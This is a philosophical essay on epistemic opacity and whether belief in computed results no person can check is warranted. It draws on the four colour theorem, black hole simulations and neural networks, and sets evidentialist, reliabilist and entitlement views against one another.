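# Epistemic opacity and warranted trust in results no person can check

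## What it means to trust a result no person can check

Some results in mathematics and science come from computations that no person has read or could read in full. The best-known example is Appel and Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Part of the proof was an argument on paper, and the rest was the output of a program that tested some 1,500 arrangements of countries and found that every one passed. Nobody can check the proof without a computer, as Appel and Haken themselves wrote, but mathematicians still believe the theorem.

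What, if anything, makes it reasonable to believe a result that no person can check? The question now applies to the simulations that climate scientists and engineers run and to the outputs of trained neural networks, as well as to the four colour theorem. The obstacle is usually called epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines it relative to a person, so that a process is opaque to someone who does not know every element of it that bears on whether its result is right. Whether such results also bring understanding is a separate question, since a mathematician can be sure that four colours suffice and have very little idea why.

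### Following the process and checking the product

Whether anyone can follow the process that produced a computed result is a separate question from whether anyone can check the result itself, though the two are easy to confuse. Either can be possible without the other, and the grounds for believing the result depend on which is possible.

"Following the process" can mean understanding its method or checking each step. A review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two ways in which a computation can be opaque: it runs too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs. The four colour computation has an explicit algorithm that people can inspect. For each arrangement of countries, or configuration, the program runs through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it to establish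 that the configuration could not occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken explain that a pass is conclusive, while a failure shows only that this way of testing was too weak. Anyone who has learned the theory can say what the program is doing and why it matters. But each additional country in the ring roughly triples the number of colourings, and the program considers each colouring several times. So people can follow the method, but the run is not surveyable, because it is not short and clear enough for a person to check step by step.

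A process can also be opaque even though people can check its result. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a large language model, a neural network that produces text, to find a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. In a cap set, no three distinct points sum to zero modulo 3. No one can say how the numerical weights inside the model led to the construction, but this hardly matters because mathematicians could inspect the construction itself.

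A result can be very strange and still be easy to check. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls William McCune's 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra. The proof was half a page long, but its substitutions were so odd that nobody had found them in 60 years.

A proof can also be too long for anyone to read. Aaronson also mentions the 2016 solution of the Pythagorean triples problem by Marijn Heule and collaborators, which came to 200 terabytes. Someone reading one 2,000-character page a minute, without breaks, would need about 190,000 years to finish it. Suppose a neural network produced a formal proof of that size, in which every line has to follow from earlier lines by stated rules. The network's process would be opaque and no person could read the whole proof, but a fairly simple program, called a proof checker, could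 test it line by line.

Sometimes a result comes with nothing to check. A neural network may output "true" for a conjecture without supplying a proof, or predict a flood for next Tuesday. The forecast can eventually be compared with what happens, but people who have to decide whether to leave their homes need a reason to believe it before then.

Most simulations don't fit neatly into any of these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), practitioners compare a simulation's output with exact solutions of the equations, where they have them, and with observations of the real system. But they often use simulation because they have no exact solution for the region that interests them, and observations tend to be sparse. They can therefore check part of the output, but seldom the part they most want to know about.

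When people can check the whole output of an opaque process, the opacity matters little, because their belief rests on the check. The hard cases are those in which a machine checks the output or nobody does.

### Warrant, reasons and defeat

*Warrant* is the general word for whatever makes a belief proper to hold when the aim is truth. A warranted belief may still be false. The philosopher Tyler Burge, who has written on computer proof, divides warrant into two kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that a *justification*, in his usage, consists in reasons that the believer has, while an *entitlement* does not consist in having reasons, and the believer need not understand it. The same encyclopedia's *Epistemic Entitlement* gives examples. A detective who believes that Smith is the murderer can point to Smith's fingerprints on the weapon and to a motive. Someone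 who believes that she ate breakfast this morning because she remembers it has little to point to, and most people think she doesn't need to point to anything.

Usage varies. Many philosophers call any belief with warrant "justified", and the word has the same broad sense in the standard definitions of evidentialism and reliabilism, two of the theories that bear on computed results.

These theories disagree largely about whether warrant depends on the reasons a person has for a belief or on the process that actually produced it. Suppose two mathematicians receive identical printouts reporting that every configuration passed. One printout comes from a sound machine, and the other comes from a machine with a fault that nobody has noticed. Both mathematicians have the same reasons to believe the result, so their beliefs are equally warranted if only reasons matter. If warrant depends on the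 process, the mathematician with the sound machine has the better warranted belief, even if she knows nothing about what makes the machine sound.

People can also lose a warrant. A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens a warrant one would otherwise have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has evidence that she has taken a mind-altering drug but still trusts her eyes when she seems to see a three-foot bumblebee. Her trust is irrational even if her eyes are working perfectly well. Similarly, learning that a computer was faulty removes the ground for believing a theorem it computed, without showing that the theorem is false. A fault that nobody suspects is not a defeater in this sense, because nobody has the information. The example of the two mathematicians with their printouts leaves open whether such a fault undermines the warrant in some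 other way.

Warrants also differ in where they get their force. Someone has to look at a car to know that it needs washing, but can know that 5 + 7 = 12 without looking at anything. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, uses examples like these to introduce the *a priori*. A warrant is a priori if it draws none of its force from sense experience, and empirical if it draws some. On Burge's conception, which Graham sets out, an a priori warrant can support a false belief and can be defeated by experience, though people often take the term to rule this out. A mathematician who learns that she had a high fever on the day she worked out a proof has an empirical reason to doubt it. But if the proof warranted her belief until then, it did so a priori, because what could overturn a belief is separate from what supports it. If any element of the overall warrant is empirical,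 however, the whole warrant is empirical.

These definitions help explain why the four colour computation interested philosophers so much. The handbook chapter *Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* labels as traditional the view that mathematical proofs are surveyable, can be known a priori and give certainty, and so convince whoever understands them. Nobody could survey the four colour proof. If belief in it also draws support from evidence that the computer worked properly, then people hold a theorem of pure mathematics on empirical grounds, though they may not if the possibility of a fault matters only as a potential defeater.

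### Believing a result, acting on it, trusting its source

Warrant applies to beliefs, and a person can act on a result without believing it. An engineer may size a beam using a simulated load, add a generous safety margin, and have no settled opinion on whether the load figure is right. Officials may evacuate a coast on a flood forecast they give a one-in-five chance of being right, because an unnecessary evacuation does less harm than a flood in a town full of people. A person can also believe a result without acting on it, as when a mathematician believes a theorem but holds back from publishing anything that depends on it. How people act depends on the stakes as well as the evidence, so routine use of a computed result does not show that people believe it, let alone that they are warranted in believing it.

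Trust in a source is different again, because it covers more than one claim. One can trust a source in general and doubt a particular result. One can also believe a result from a source one does not trust, as a suspicious mathematician might believe in the 512 points after going through them. But very often trust in the source is all that a person has. The computer scientist Lipton (2009) writes in *The four color theorem* that he tends to believe the 1976 proof is correct, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming, and he admires Haken for insisting that earlier mathematicians had done four-fifths of the work: "Someone like that deserves to be right." Haken's modesty is poor evidence about 1,500 configurations, and an insider's account of the programming is rather better but still falls well short of a check.

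Some philosophers of simulation base trust in results mainly on trust in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hubig and Kaminski hold that the best reasons for believing a simulation's results lie in the modellers' practical skill. Symons and Alvarado disagree. They argue that a simulation needs its own warrant, because even if a person is right to trust the experts, and the experts are right to trust the methods they use to build it, it does not follow that anyone is right to trust the simulation itself.

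### Why reliance on experts does not settle the matter

People already trust results they cannot check themselves. Patients believe radiologists, physicists rely on detectors that their colleagues designed, and no single member of a large experiment understands all of it. If this trust is reasonable, does trusting a computer's result raise any new problem?

Humphreys accepts the parallel but holds that the opacity has a very different source. When a group divides up a proof or an experiment, no one person understands all of it, but someone can ordinarily check each part and recheck it if a doubt arises. The computations in most simulations, however, are so fast and complex that, in Humphreys's view, no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them.

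Graham describes Sally, who knows that 65,537 is a prime number and tells Rick. On Burge's account, Rick then knows it too, partly because Sally's warrant supports his belief, although he may never see her proof. Rick's belief can be traced back to a person who did the reasoning, whereas belief in the four colour theorem traces back, at a crucial point, to a computer run. The dispute is over whether a computer run can support a belief as Sally's proof does, and the fact that everyone relies on people like Sally cannot settle it.

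Defenders of the comparison can reply that a person could check any single colouring in the four colour computation, and only their number prevents checking them all, so perhaps the run resembles a vast collaboration with too few members. That seems a fair point about methods that people can follow. It helps much less with a neural network, where a person can verify any multiplication without learning whether the answer is right.

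### Three answers to the opening case

*Evidentialists* hold that a belief is justified only if it fits the evidence the believer has. For them, the computer's output supports the four colour theorem only if the believer also has evidence that the program and machine are reliable. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko took this kind of position in 1979 and concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is empirical.

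Burge holds that people are entitled by default to rely on perception, memory and the word of others without first collecting evidence that these sources are reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he extended this idea to computer-assisted proofs in 1998. On this view, someone who reads the output may accept it unless she has reason to think something went wrong. Burge argued at the time that the warrant could be a priori.

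Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show this. Durán and Formanek defend a version for computers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as computational reliabilism. On this version, researchers may believe a result because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can inspect how that process works. On the simplest form of reliabilism, belief in the four colour theorem is justified if the program and the machine were in fact reliable, and unjustified if they were not, even if the believer had good reasons to trust them.

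## Epistemic opacity: Humphreys's definition and its revisions

Evidentialists, Burge and the reliabilists disagree about how much it matters that nobody can follow a computation in full. To judge between them, we need a more exact account of what people lack when they cannot follow one. Much of the literature starts from the definition the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, and a good deal of it is devoted to repairing that definition.

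### The definition, clause by clause

On Humphreys's full definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t just when X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. If E is the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) is the set of elements that X knows at t, the process is opaque to X at t exactly when E is not a subset of K(X, t). A process is therefore opaque to X even if X fails to know only one relevant element.

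Opacity here is a property of a *process*. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that an equation or an algorithm is not opaque in itself. Humphreys likewise holds that a file of code is not a simulation until a machine runs it. Someone can therefore know every line of a program and still find a run of it opaque.

Opacity is also relative to an *agent* and a *time*. A run may be more opaque to a new student than to the person who wrote the program, and the student may catch up by the end of the year. Philosophers often call simulations opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, proposes that they mean opaque to a person or scientist of average ability.

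Humphreys's definition depends mostly on the phrase *epistemically relevant elements*, which is the part he explains least. He notes that which elements are relevant varies with the kind of process. In a proof, one reader may treat a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count. For a simulation, he has in mind the computational steps that lead from the model to the output.

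A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Because the definition concerns all the elements together, a process can be essentially opaque even if a person could follow any one of its steps, as the four colour computation shows.

In his 2004 book, Humphreys used only the plain term "epistemically opaque". He explains in a footnote to the 2009 article that he had since come to find it useful to separate a weaker sense from a stronger one. He doesn't elaborate, but the reason is clearly that in the weaker sense nearly everything is opaque to somebody. Long division, for example, is opaque to a child who has not learned it. Only the stronger sense captures his claim that some computations are beyond people altogether.

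### The anthropocentric predicament

Humphreys thinks that essential opacity changes the philosophy of science. Philosophers from Locke to Kuhn wrote about knowledge that people gather, judge and possess, but scientists now use methods that exceed human abilities and that people must still evaluate. He calls this the *anthropocentric predicament*. It differs from the old problem of understanding the world from a human point of view. Traditional theories at least suit human minds, whereas the form of a simulation is a compromise between what the computer requires and what its users can read.

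Humphreys distinguished two settings. In the *hybrid scenario*, people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part. In the *automated scenario*, machines do all of it, and one can ignore human cognitive limits when asking how the science works. He found the automated scenario more philosophically interesting, but he expected the hybrid scenario to last for the near term and confined his argument to it.

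He also claims that "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" already exist in a growing number of fields. This claim goes well beyond opacity, because an authority is a source that people do well to believe, and a machine that calculates faster than anyone is not necessarily one. Humphreys gives the claim one sentence. Any support for it has to come from outside his definition, which concerns what people know about a process, not how well the process performs.

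### Is any of this new?

Humphreys wrote the article in reply to Frigg and Reiss, who argue in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems". Frigg and Reiss reject other philosophers' claims that simulations create parallel worlds, require a new theory of knowledge, relate to real systems in a new way, and belong somewhere between theory and experiment. They note that researchers who expose mice to cigarette smoke also study one system to learn about another, and that nobody thinks this research requires a new philosophy of science.

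Frigg and Reiss's argument about knowledge depends on the distinction practitioners make between *verification* and *validation*. Verification means checking whether the computer has solved the model's equations closely enough, and validation means checking whether the equations describe the real system. Frigg and Reiss regard verification as a purely mathematical matter. They consider validation a serious problem, but one that arises just as much for a model that someone can solve on paper.

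Frigg and Reiss give the example of a pendulum with a hinged arm. One can solve the equation of motion on paper when the hinge is locked, but needs numerical methods when it is free. The symbols stand for the same angles and momenta in both cases. If a mathematician found an exact solution for the free hinge, Frigg and Reiss say, nobody would have to rethink how the model relates to the world.

Humphreys answers that the exact solution would make a difference, because it would remove the opacity between the model and its application. He adds that a problem can be both mathematical and philosophical, as the four colour proof was. He objects most strongly to their suggestion that nothing would be lost if a future computer could calculate every state instantly. A prediction has to arrive before the event, and a weather model that took a million years to run would predict nothing, so what people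 can learn from computation depends on what machines can do in practice. He does give up the parallel worlds, which he says he never believed in.

Frigg and Reiss make a concession that seems more important than the quarrel over novelty. When a model solved on paper disagrees with the data, a researcher who has solved it correctly knows that the modelling assumptions are wrong. When a computed model disagrees, either the assumptions or the calculation may be wrong, and even when it agrees, errors in the two may have cancelled out. Frigg and Reiss recognise this as a version of the Duhem problem, in which a test bears on several assumptions at once and a failure does not show which of them is wrong. They call it new in the context of modelling. So both sides accept that mistakes are harder to locate when people cannot solve a model themselves.

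### One simulation: the gas around Sagittarius A*

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss a current example of this difficulty. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, observed Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, in 2017 and released an image of it in 2022. The image does not depend on simulations of the source. The researchers produced it by several methods. They trusted the features on which the methods agreed, such as the bright ring, and treated the positions of bright spots along it as artefacts. But to infer physical properties such as the black hole's mass from the image, they rely on general-relativistic magnetohydrodynamic (GRMHD) simulations, which model hot plasma in a strong gravitational field.

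When Humphreys's definition is applied to one of these simulations, the process is a single run, which starts from a black hole with a given mass and spin and a ring of magnetised gas, and ends with a simulated picture of the source. The agent is any member of the collaboration, and the time is 2022. The relevant elements are the calculations that update the state of the gas from one moment to the next and trace the light to the observer. The run was opaque to every member of the collaboration because none of them had followed all of these calculations, and it was essentially opaque because no human being could.

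The same reasoning applies to GRMHD simulations of M87*, the other black hole that the telescope has imaged. However, Doboszewski and Elder report that a clear class of models reproduces the properties of M87*, while no single model reproduces those of Sagittarius A*.

The collaboration compared its models of Sagittarius A* with eleven facts drawn from observation. Five came from the telescope's own data on the size and shape of the source, four came from other observations, and two concerned how the source varies over time. None of the standard models matched all eleven, although two matched the nine that did not concern variability. The researchers then relaxed some of the standard assumptions, for instance by letting the disk of gas tilt relative to the black hole's spin. Six of the resulting exploratory models matched all eleven facts at first, but each failed to match at least one when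 it was run for longer.

Doboszewski and Elder call the models opaque in a sense they take from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, which does not depend on the number of computational steps. Winsberg applied the word to climate models because the modellers do not fully understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures. The collaboration listed possible causes, including missing physics, a wrongly measured or applied constraint, and a numerical problem in the predictions, but could not say which was responsible. This is very much the situation Frigg and Reiss had described.

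The number of computational steps therefore does not separate the troublesome simulations from the useful ones. The researchers have reason to doubt their models of Sagittarius A* because the models failed tests. They could see those failures without following the calculations, but the opacity makes the models hard to repair.

### Steps, modules and bad code

Beisbart argues that Humphreys faces a dilemma over how finely to divide a run into elements. One can treat the whole run as a single computation that solves some equations, or divide it into the system's state at each moment, every function call, or every addition. Large elements are plainly relevant, but there are few enough for a scientist to examine, so the simulation isn't opaque. Additions are far too numerous to examine, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, and if they aren't, the simulation again isn't opaque.

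Durán and Formanek repair the definition by treating the run as a justification, in effect an argument from the model's assumptions to its output, and calling it opaque to an agent who cannot survey all the steps. Beisbart agrees that this avoids the dilemma, since the whole is too long to check by hand however one divides it. But he objects that opacity then becomes another name for the familiar problem of verification, which researchers handle by testing their programs on problems with known solutions.

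In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Newman blames the opacity of simulations on developers' neglect of good software engineering, not on human limits. Good software engineering keeps human error under control and programs maintainable. Neglecting it creates what programmers call technical debt, the problems that bad code causes later. Newman thinks this debt causes the supposedly new difficulty of testing the parts of a complex model separately.

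The strength of his argument depends on what counts as a "relevant element". In 2004 Humphreys described a transparent process as one that an agent can break into modular steps, each acceptable on its own and in combination with the rest. Greif quotes the passage in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Well-organised code with a test for each module might meet that standard, even though nobody could repeat every addition. But if every addition counts as a relevant element, good engineering cannot make a long run transparent. In the case of Sagittarius A*, tidy code might remove doubts about the numerical methods, but it would not supply missing physics or correct a bad measurement.

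### Degrees of opacity

San Pedro keeps Humphreys's definitions but argues that opacity comes in degrees and should not be treated as a yes-or-no property. A person can know more about a process this year than last, know more about it than someone else does, or find it harder to follow than another process. Essential opacity also comes in degrees, but an agent cannot reduce it below a level set by her abilities.

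He illustrates how experts reduce opacity with a simple pendulum, whose motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle from the vertical, L the length of the pendulum and g the acceleration due to gravity. San Pedro treats this as an equation that calls for a computer. For small swings, however, a physicist can replace sin θ with θ, and the new equation has the solution

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

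where θ₀ is the size of the swing. Anyone who knows some calculus can check it. Expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one, and San Pedro concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque.

One might object that a problem solved on paper is no longer a computer simulation. San Pedro replies that "simulation" can cover the whole process of choosing, simplifying and solving a model, and that someone still has to calculate numbers from the formula. He only partly answers the worry that the expert's know-how merely absorbs the opacity.

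A simpler difficulty is that the transparent process is accurate only for small swings, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know about wide ones. At a tenth of a radian, about 6 degrees, θ exceeds sin θ by less than 0.2 per cent, but at one radian, about 57 degrees, it exceeds it by 19 per cent. The pendulum is also an odd choice of example, since mathematicians worked out an exact solution for wide swings in the nineteenth century, using elliptic functions. San Pedro grants that experts usually cannot remove opacity completely from simulations of complex systems.

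It still makes sense to speak of degrees of opacity, as long as we don't measure them by the share of steps a person has checked. If a mathematician has checked all but one line of a proof and that line is wrong, the proof is invalid.

### Opacity as resistance to understanding

Beisbart mainly objects that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked them all. Nothing is opaque to her on Humphreys's definition, but she may still not understand why the computations led to their results. For example, she may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step without grasping which earlier values made it do so. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong.

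Beisbart therefore returns to the ordinary meaning of the word and treats opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. On this account, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its typical outcomes arise. Opacity is then a matter of degree, and the definition covers experiments as well as computations.

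His example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which projected that average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart thinks it is not too hard to know why the model gave that figure. A scientist has to know the initial conditions, the model's equations, and that the program solved them well enough. Understanding why is much harder, because she has to work out how the figure would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently, or what change would have produced 0.32 metres instead.

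She could change the model and run it again, but Beisbart answers that this is slow and expensive. On one processor, a low-resolution version of the model took about four hours to simulate a month. At that rate, the run from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. She may also learn from repeated runs only that increasing one quantity increases another, when she wants to know by how much.

This is probably the best account of what people ordinarily mean when they complain that a simulation is opaque. It also makes opacity less closely connected to warrant. The scientist who cannot say how clouds affect the 0.44 metres may still have excellent evidence that the program solved its equations, and that evidence bears on whether to believe the figure as an output of the model. Her lack of understanding matters indirectly, because understanding helps people find bugs and judge whether a result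 will hold for the real climate.

### Opacity that does not depend on the agent

In all these accounts, opacity depends at least partly on what people can survey, how they write code or what they find hard. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that an agent's limitations cannot explain some opacity in simulations and machine learning, because it does not arise from those limitations or change when they do. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

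If a program draws random numbers from a physical source and keeps no record of them, nobody can retrace the run afterwards, however fast or clever they are. Humphreys's basic definition covers this case because it requires only that the agent lacks the relevant knowledge, for whatever reason. His essential version fits badly because it attributes that lack to the agent's nature. The difference matters if people hope to hand the checking to a more capable machine. A run that is opaque only because it is long might be transparent to such a machine, but the machine still could not retrace the run whose random numbers were lost.

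Kathleen Creel classifies opacity by what people don't know rather than by who is responsible for it. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise her account, a computation can be transparent in three ways. People may know how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how the program actually ran, including the hardware and input data. Duede and Davey also use this distinction in their work on computer proof.

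In these terms, the four colour computation is transparent as an algorithm and as code, but not as a run. In the example of the two printouts, the unnoticed fault is also in the run, so knowing the algorithm and the code would not reveal it.

### What changes with a trained neural network

A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts over many examples during training. Both training and use are opaque under Humphreys's definition, because nobody can follow all the adjustments or all the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. But following them would achieve less than it would for a simulation. If Susan checked every step of a climate simulation, she would learn that the output follows from the model's equations, and physics gives her independent reasons to take many of those equations seriously. The same check on a network would show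 her that the output follows from its weights, which nobody has independent reasons to believe.

Beisbart's revision therefore matters more for networks than for simulations, and so does a distinction drawn by Florian Boge. As Greif explains it, Boge distinguishes a lack of insight into how a model operates from a lack of insight into what it represents, and regards the second as characteristic of machine learning. Doboszewski and Elder give an example from cosmology. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained networks on about a million simulated galaxies, and a network could then estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. But networks trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and nobody can easily say what they had learned that works only in the first family.

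Newman's remedy does little to solve this problem, because programmers can write flawless training code and still not know what the weights represent. Creel's distinction helps identify what they lack, which is an understanding of how the trained network works as a whole. A team may lack this even if it knows the training algorithm, has read the code and has kept a full record of the run.

San Pedro's degrees of opacity remain useful because designers can make a network-based method partly inspectable. Doboszewski and Elder describe R2D2, which produces images from radio telescope data using a series of networks, each improving on the previous network's image. Each network is still a black box, but people can inspect the intermediate images and see finer detail appear from stage to stage.

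### From opacity to lack of warrant

The fact that nobody knows all the relevant elements of a process does not by itself imply that nobody is warranted in believing its result. That inference needs a further premise, that a person is warranted in believing a result only if she knows all the relevant elements of the process behind it. Many people nonetheless find the inference natural. David Watson, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, asks how we can be sure that a model is right when we have no idea why it predicts what it does. His question is fair, but it cannot be answered from Humphreys's definition.

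Humphreys does not assert that premise. He mentions the long-standing issue of whether users of a scientific instrument need to know what happens inside it to know that its display is accurate. As a general claim, the premise is very hard to believe, since people remember their breakfast without knowing all the elements of the process by which they remember it.

One could build the premise into the definition by counting an element as relevant only if a person must know it to be warranted in trusting the result. The inference would then be valid, but the number of steps in a simulation would no longer show that it is opaque. One would first have to show that warrant requires knowing those steps, which is the point in dispute. If "relevant" means only that an element bears on whether the result is right, simulations are clearly opaque, but the extra premise still needs an argument.

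The premise also gives the wrong answer in some cases. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, and astronomers used the volunteers' classifications to train a neural network, which then picked out 2,487 new candidates. Experts confirmed 1,701 of them. The astronomers can accept those 1,701 without knowing how the network found them. Accepting all 2,487 on the network's output alone would have been rash because the experts did not confirm nearly 800 of them, not because the network is opaque.

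Doboszewski and Elder would not trust a discovery that rested mainly on machine learning without independent evidence or an argument that the method is reliable. But they think researchers can establish the reliability of an opaque method without following its computation, if they train it on a wide enough range of possibilities, keep track of its biases, and either test it where other methods have already given answers or compare its results with independent ones. Vaassen (2022) similarly describes many decision algorithms as "opaque even when they are reliable". Schliesser (2026) restates the concept of opacity in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*. He has in mind processes whose output people already know to be true, useful or otherwise desirable, so on his version opacity can hardly count against the output by itself.

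Opacity removes one source of warrant, which is having gone through the steps oneself. Evidentialists and computational reliabilists can both accept this. Either may still conclude that a given result deserves no belief, but they need to know more about the process than the fact that nobody can follow it.

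## The evidentialist view: trust needs evidence that the machine is reliable

When nobody can go through the steps of a computation, a natural alternative is to ask for some reason to think the machine is reliable. Evidentialists hold that without such a reason, a person is not justified in believing the output, however accurate the machine is.

Feldman and Conee (1985) gave the view its standard statement in *Evidentialism*. A person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. Under their principle EJ, one of these attitudes is justified for her at a given time exactly when it fits the evidence she has then. If she is looking at a green lawn in daylight, her evidence fits the belief that something green is in front of her. If she wonders whether the number of ducks in existence is even or odd, her evidence favours neither answer, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgement.

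Evidence in this sense includes more than statements a person could offer as premises. A review of Conee and Feldman's later book, also called *Evidentialism*, points out that they count internal states other than beliefs, such as the experience of seeing green. But EJ gives no weight to how well someone collected their evidence. Feldman and Conee discuss a young physicist who is so pleased with the paper he has just presented that he fails to hear a colleague's devastating objection. If he really didn't notice it, they say, he is as justified in believing his theory as he was before, though his inattention reflects poorly on him.

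They also distinguish having evidence from using it. A mathematician might have excellent evidence for the four colour theorem but believe it only because she likes the sound of it. Her belief would be justified but not *well-founded*. To be well-founded, it must be based on evidence that supports it, and her wider evidence must not count against it.

### Accuracy the believer knows nothing about

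The best argument for the view comes from cases where someone is reliably right but has no reason to think so. Feldman and Conee borrow one from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. A clairvoyant comes to believe, through his clairvoyance, that the President is in New York City. He has no evidence that he is clairvoyant and no other reason to think the President is there. Feldman and Conee think it obvious that his belief is not well-founded, even though a reliable process caused it.

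In a similar case with a machine, a woman buys two sealed boxes at a house clearance. Each has a keypad for entering a statement of arithmetic and a lamp that turns green or red. One contains a flawless calculator whose lamp turns green for true statements, and the other a circuit that picks a colour at random. The boxes have no labels, and she has never tried them. She enters a statement about a twelve-digit number into the first box, sees green, and believes the statement.

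She would have believed it just as readily if the second box had shown green, and she had no reason to prefer the first. Her luck in picking the right box seems no better a ground for belief than luck in guessing the answer. She could get better grounds by entering a few dozen sums that she can do on paper, although how much such a record supports is a further question.

The two mathematicians with identical printouts both had reasons to trust their machines, though one machine had a hidden fault. The woman with the good box had a machine that worked perfectly, but she had no reason to trust it. Someone who thinks that she was unreasonable to trust it and got lucky, and that the mathematician with the faulty machine was merely unlucky, already accepts much of the evidentialist view.

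### What Appel and Haken's computer did

People seldom believe a mathematical theorem because of the output of a machine whose workings they cannot inspect. The four colour theorem raised the issue because it was the first mainstream problem of general interest to mathematicians that anyone had solved by computer (Womack, 1993, *The Crucial Role of Proof*). What mathematicians had to take on trust depends on which part of the work the computer did.

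The problem dates from 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of a map (Wilson 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). Appel and Haken took their strategy from Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a supposed proof in 1879. If some map needs five colours, there must be a smallest map that does. Kempe tried to show in two steps that this smallest map could not exist. He first found a set of configurations that is *unavoidable*, meaning that every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. He then tried to show that each configuration is *reducible*, meaning that it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. If both steps succeed, the smallest map would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain, so no such map exists.

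Kempe's set had only four members: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Anyone could have surveyed his argument about five neighbours in an afternoon, but it was wrong, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood pointed this out.

Appel and Haken replaced the faulty case with a large number of bigger configurations. They found these by a method called *discharging*, which they took over from Heinrich Heesch. Replace each country with a point and join two points when their countries share a border, so that the map becomes a network of triangles. Then give each point with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. If there are V points, E lines and F triangles (counting the region outside), Euler's formula gives

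V − E + F = 2.

Each triangle has three sides and each line borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E. The numbers of neighbours add up to 2E, and the total charge is therefore

6V − 2E = 12.

The total charge is positive for every map. Moving charge between points by a fixed rule, without creating or destroying any, must leave at least one point positive. A list of all the surroundings in which a point can end up positive is an unavoidable set.

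Appel and Haken illustrate this with a simple rule for networks in which every point has at least five neighbours. Each point with exactly five neighbours starts with a charge of 1 and gives 1/5 to each neighbour that has seven or more neighbours. It keeps some charge only if it is joined to a point with five or six neighbours. A point with seven neighbours starts at −1 and can become positive only if at least six of them have five neighbours each, in which case two of those six are joined. A point with eight or more neighbours can never become positive. So every such network contains either two joined points with five neighbours each, or a point with five neighbours joined to a point with six. These two configurations form an unavoidable set, but neither is reducible, so the set doesn't prove the theorem.

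The real proof needed a far more complicated rule, which Appel and Haken changed about 500 times when they ran into configurations that resisted reduction. They used a program for discharging in the early years but gave it up in late 1975 and did the final discharging by hand, analysing some 10,000 neighbourhoods. The computer tested more than 2,000 configurations for reducibility, and the final proof used 1,482 of them. The whole project took 1,200 hours on three machines.

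Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, put the number of configurations at 1,834. According to the encyclopedia article *Four color theorem*, that was the size of an earlier set, which Appel and Haken later cut to 1,482. Duede and Davey also call the configurations "possible counterexamples" to the theorem, which is misleading because a configuration is only a fragment of a map.

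### Who checked the proof, and what they found

Appel and Haken estimated that a person could check the discharging by hand in a couple of months. The reducibility tests would take far longer. A ring of 14 countries, the largest size in the proof, can be coloured in 199,291 ways, even if one ignores which colour is which. Someone who examined one colouring a minute, day and night, would need about 138 days to go through them once for a single configuration.

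The referees for the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* checked the discharging from the authors' notes and checked the reductions by running an independent program.

Mathematicians disagreed about whether to worry about the computer's part of the proof or the part done by hand. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's story of a talk that Haken's son gave at Berkeley in 1977. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

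The younger listeners had a point. In the 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an electrical engineering student, found an error in the proof. Bellenot writes in *Color My World* that it was in the discharging. Appel and Haken replied in 1986 with a classification of the errors and a routine for correcting them, and argued that Schmidt's main error did not affect the result, but rumours that the proof had failed persisted. Lipton writes that several details were wrong and needed fixing, and that some people regard the later proof by Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas as the first complete one. Bellenot says those four chose to find their own proof rather than work through Appel and Haken's.

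The best-known mistake was therefore in the part that people had checked. This makes it hard to treat human checking as the standard that the computer failed to meet, though it doesn't show that the program was free of bugs.

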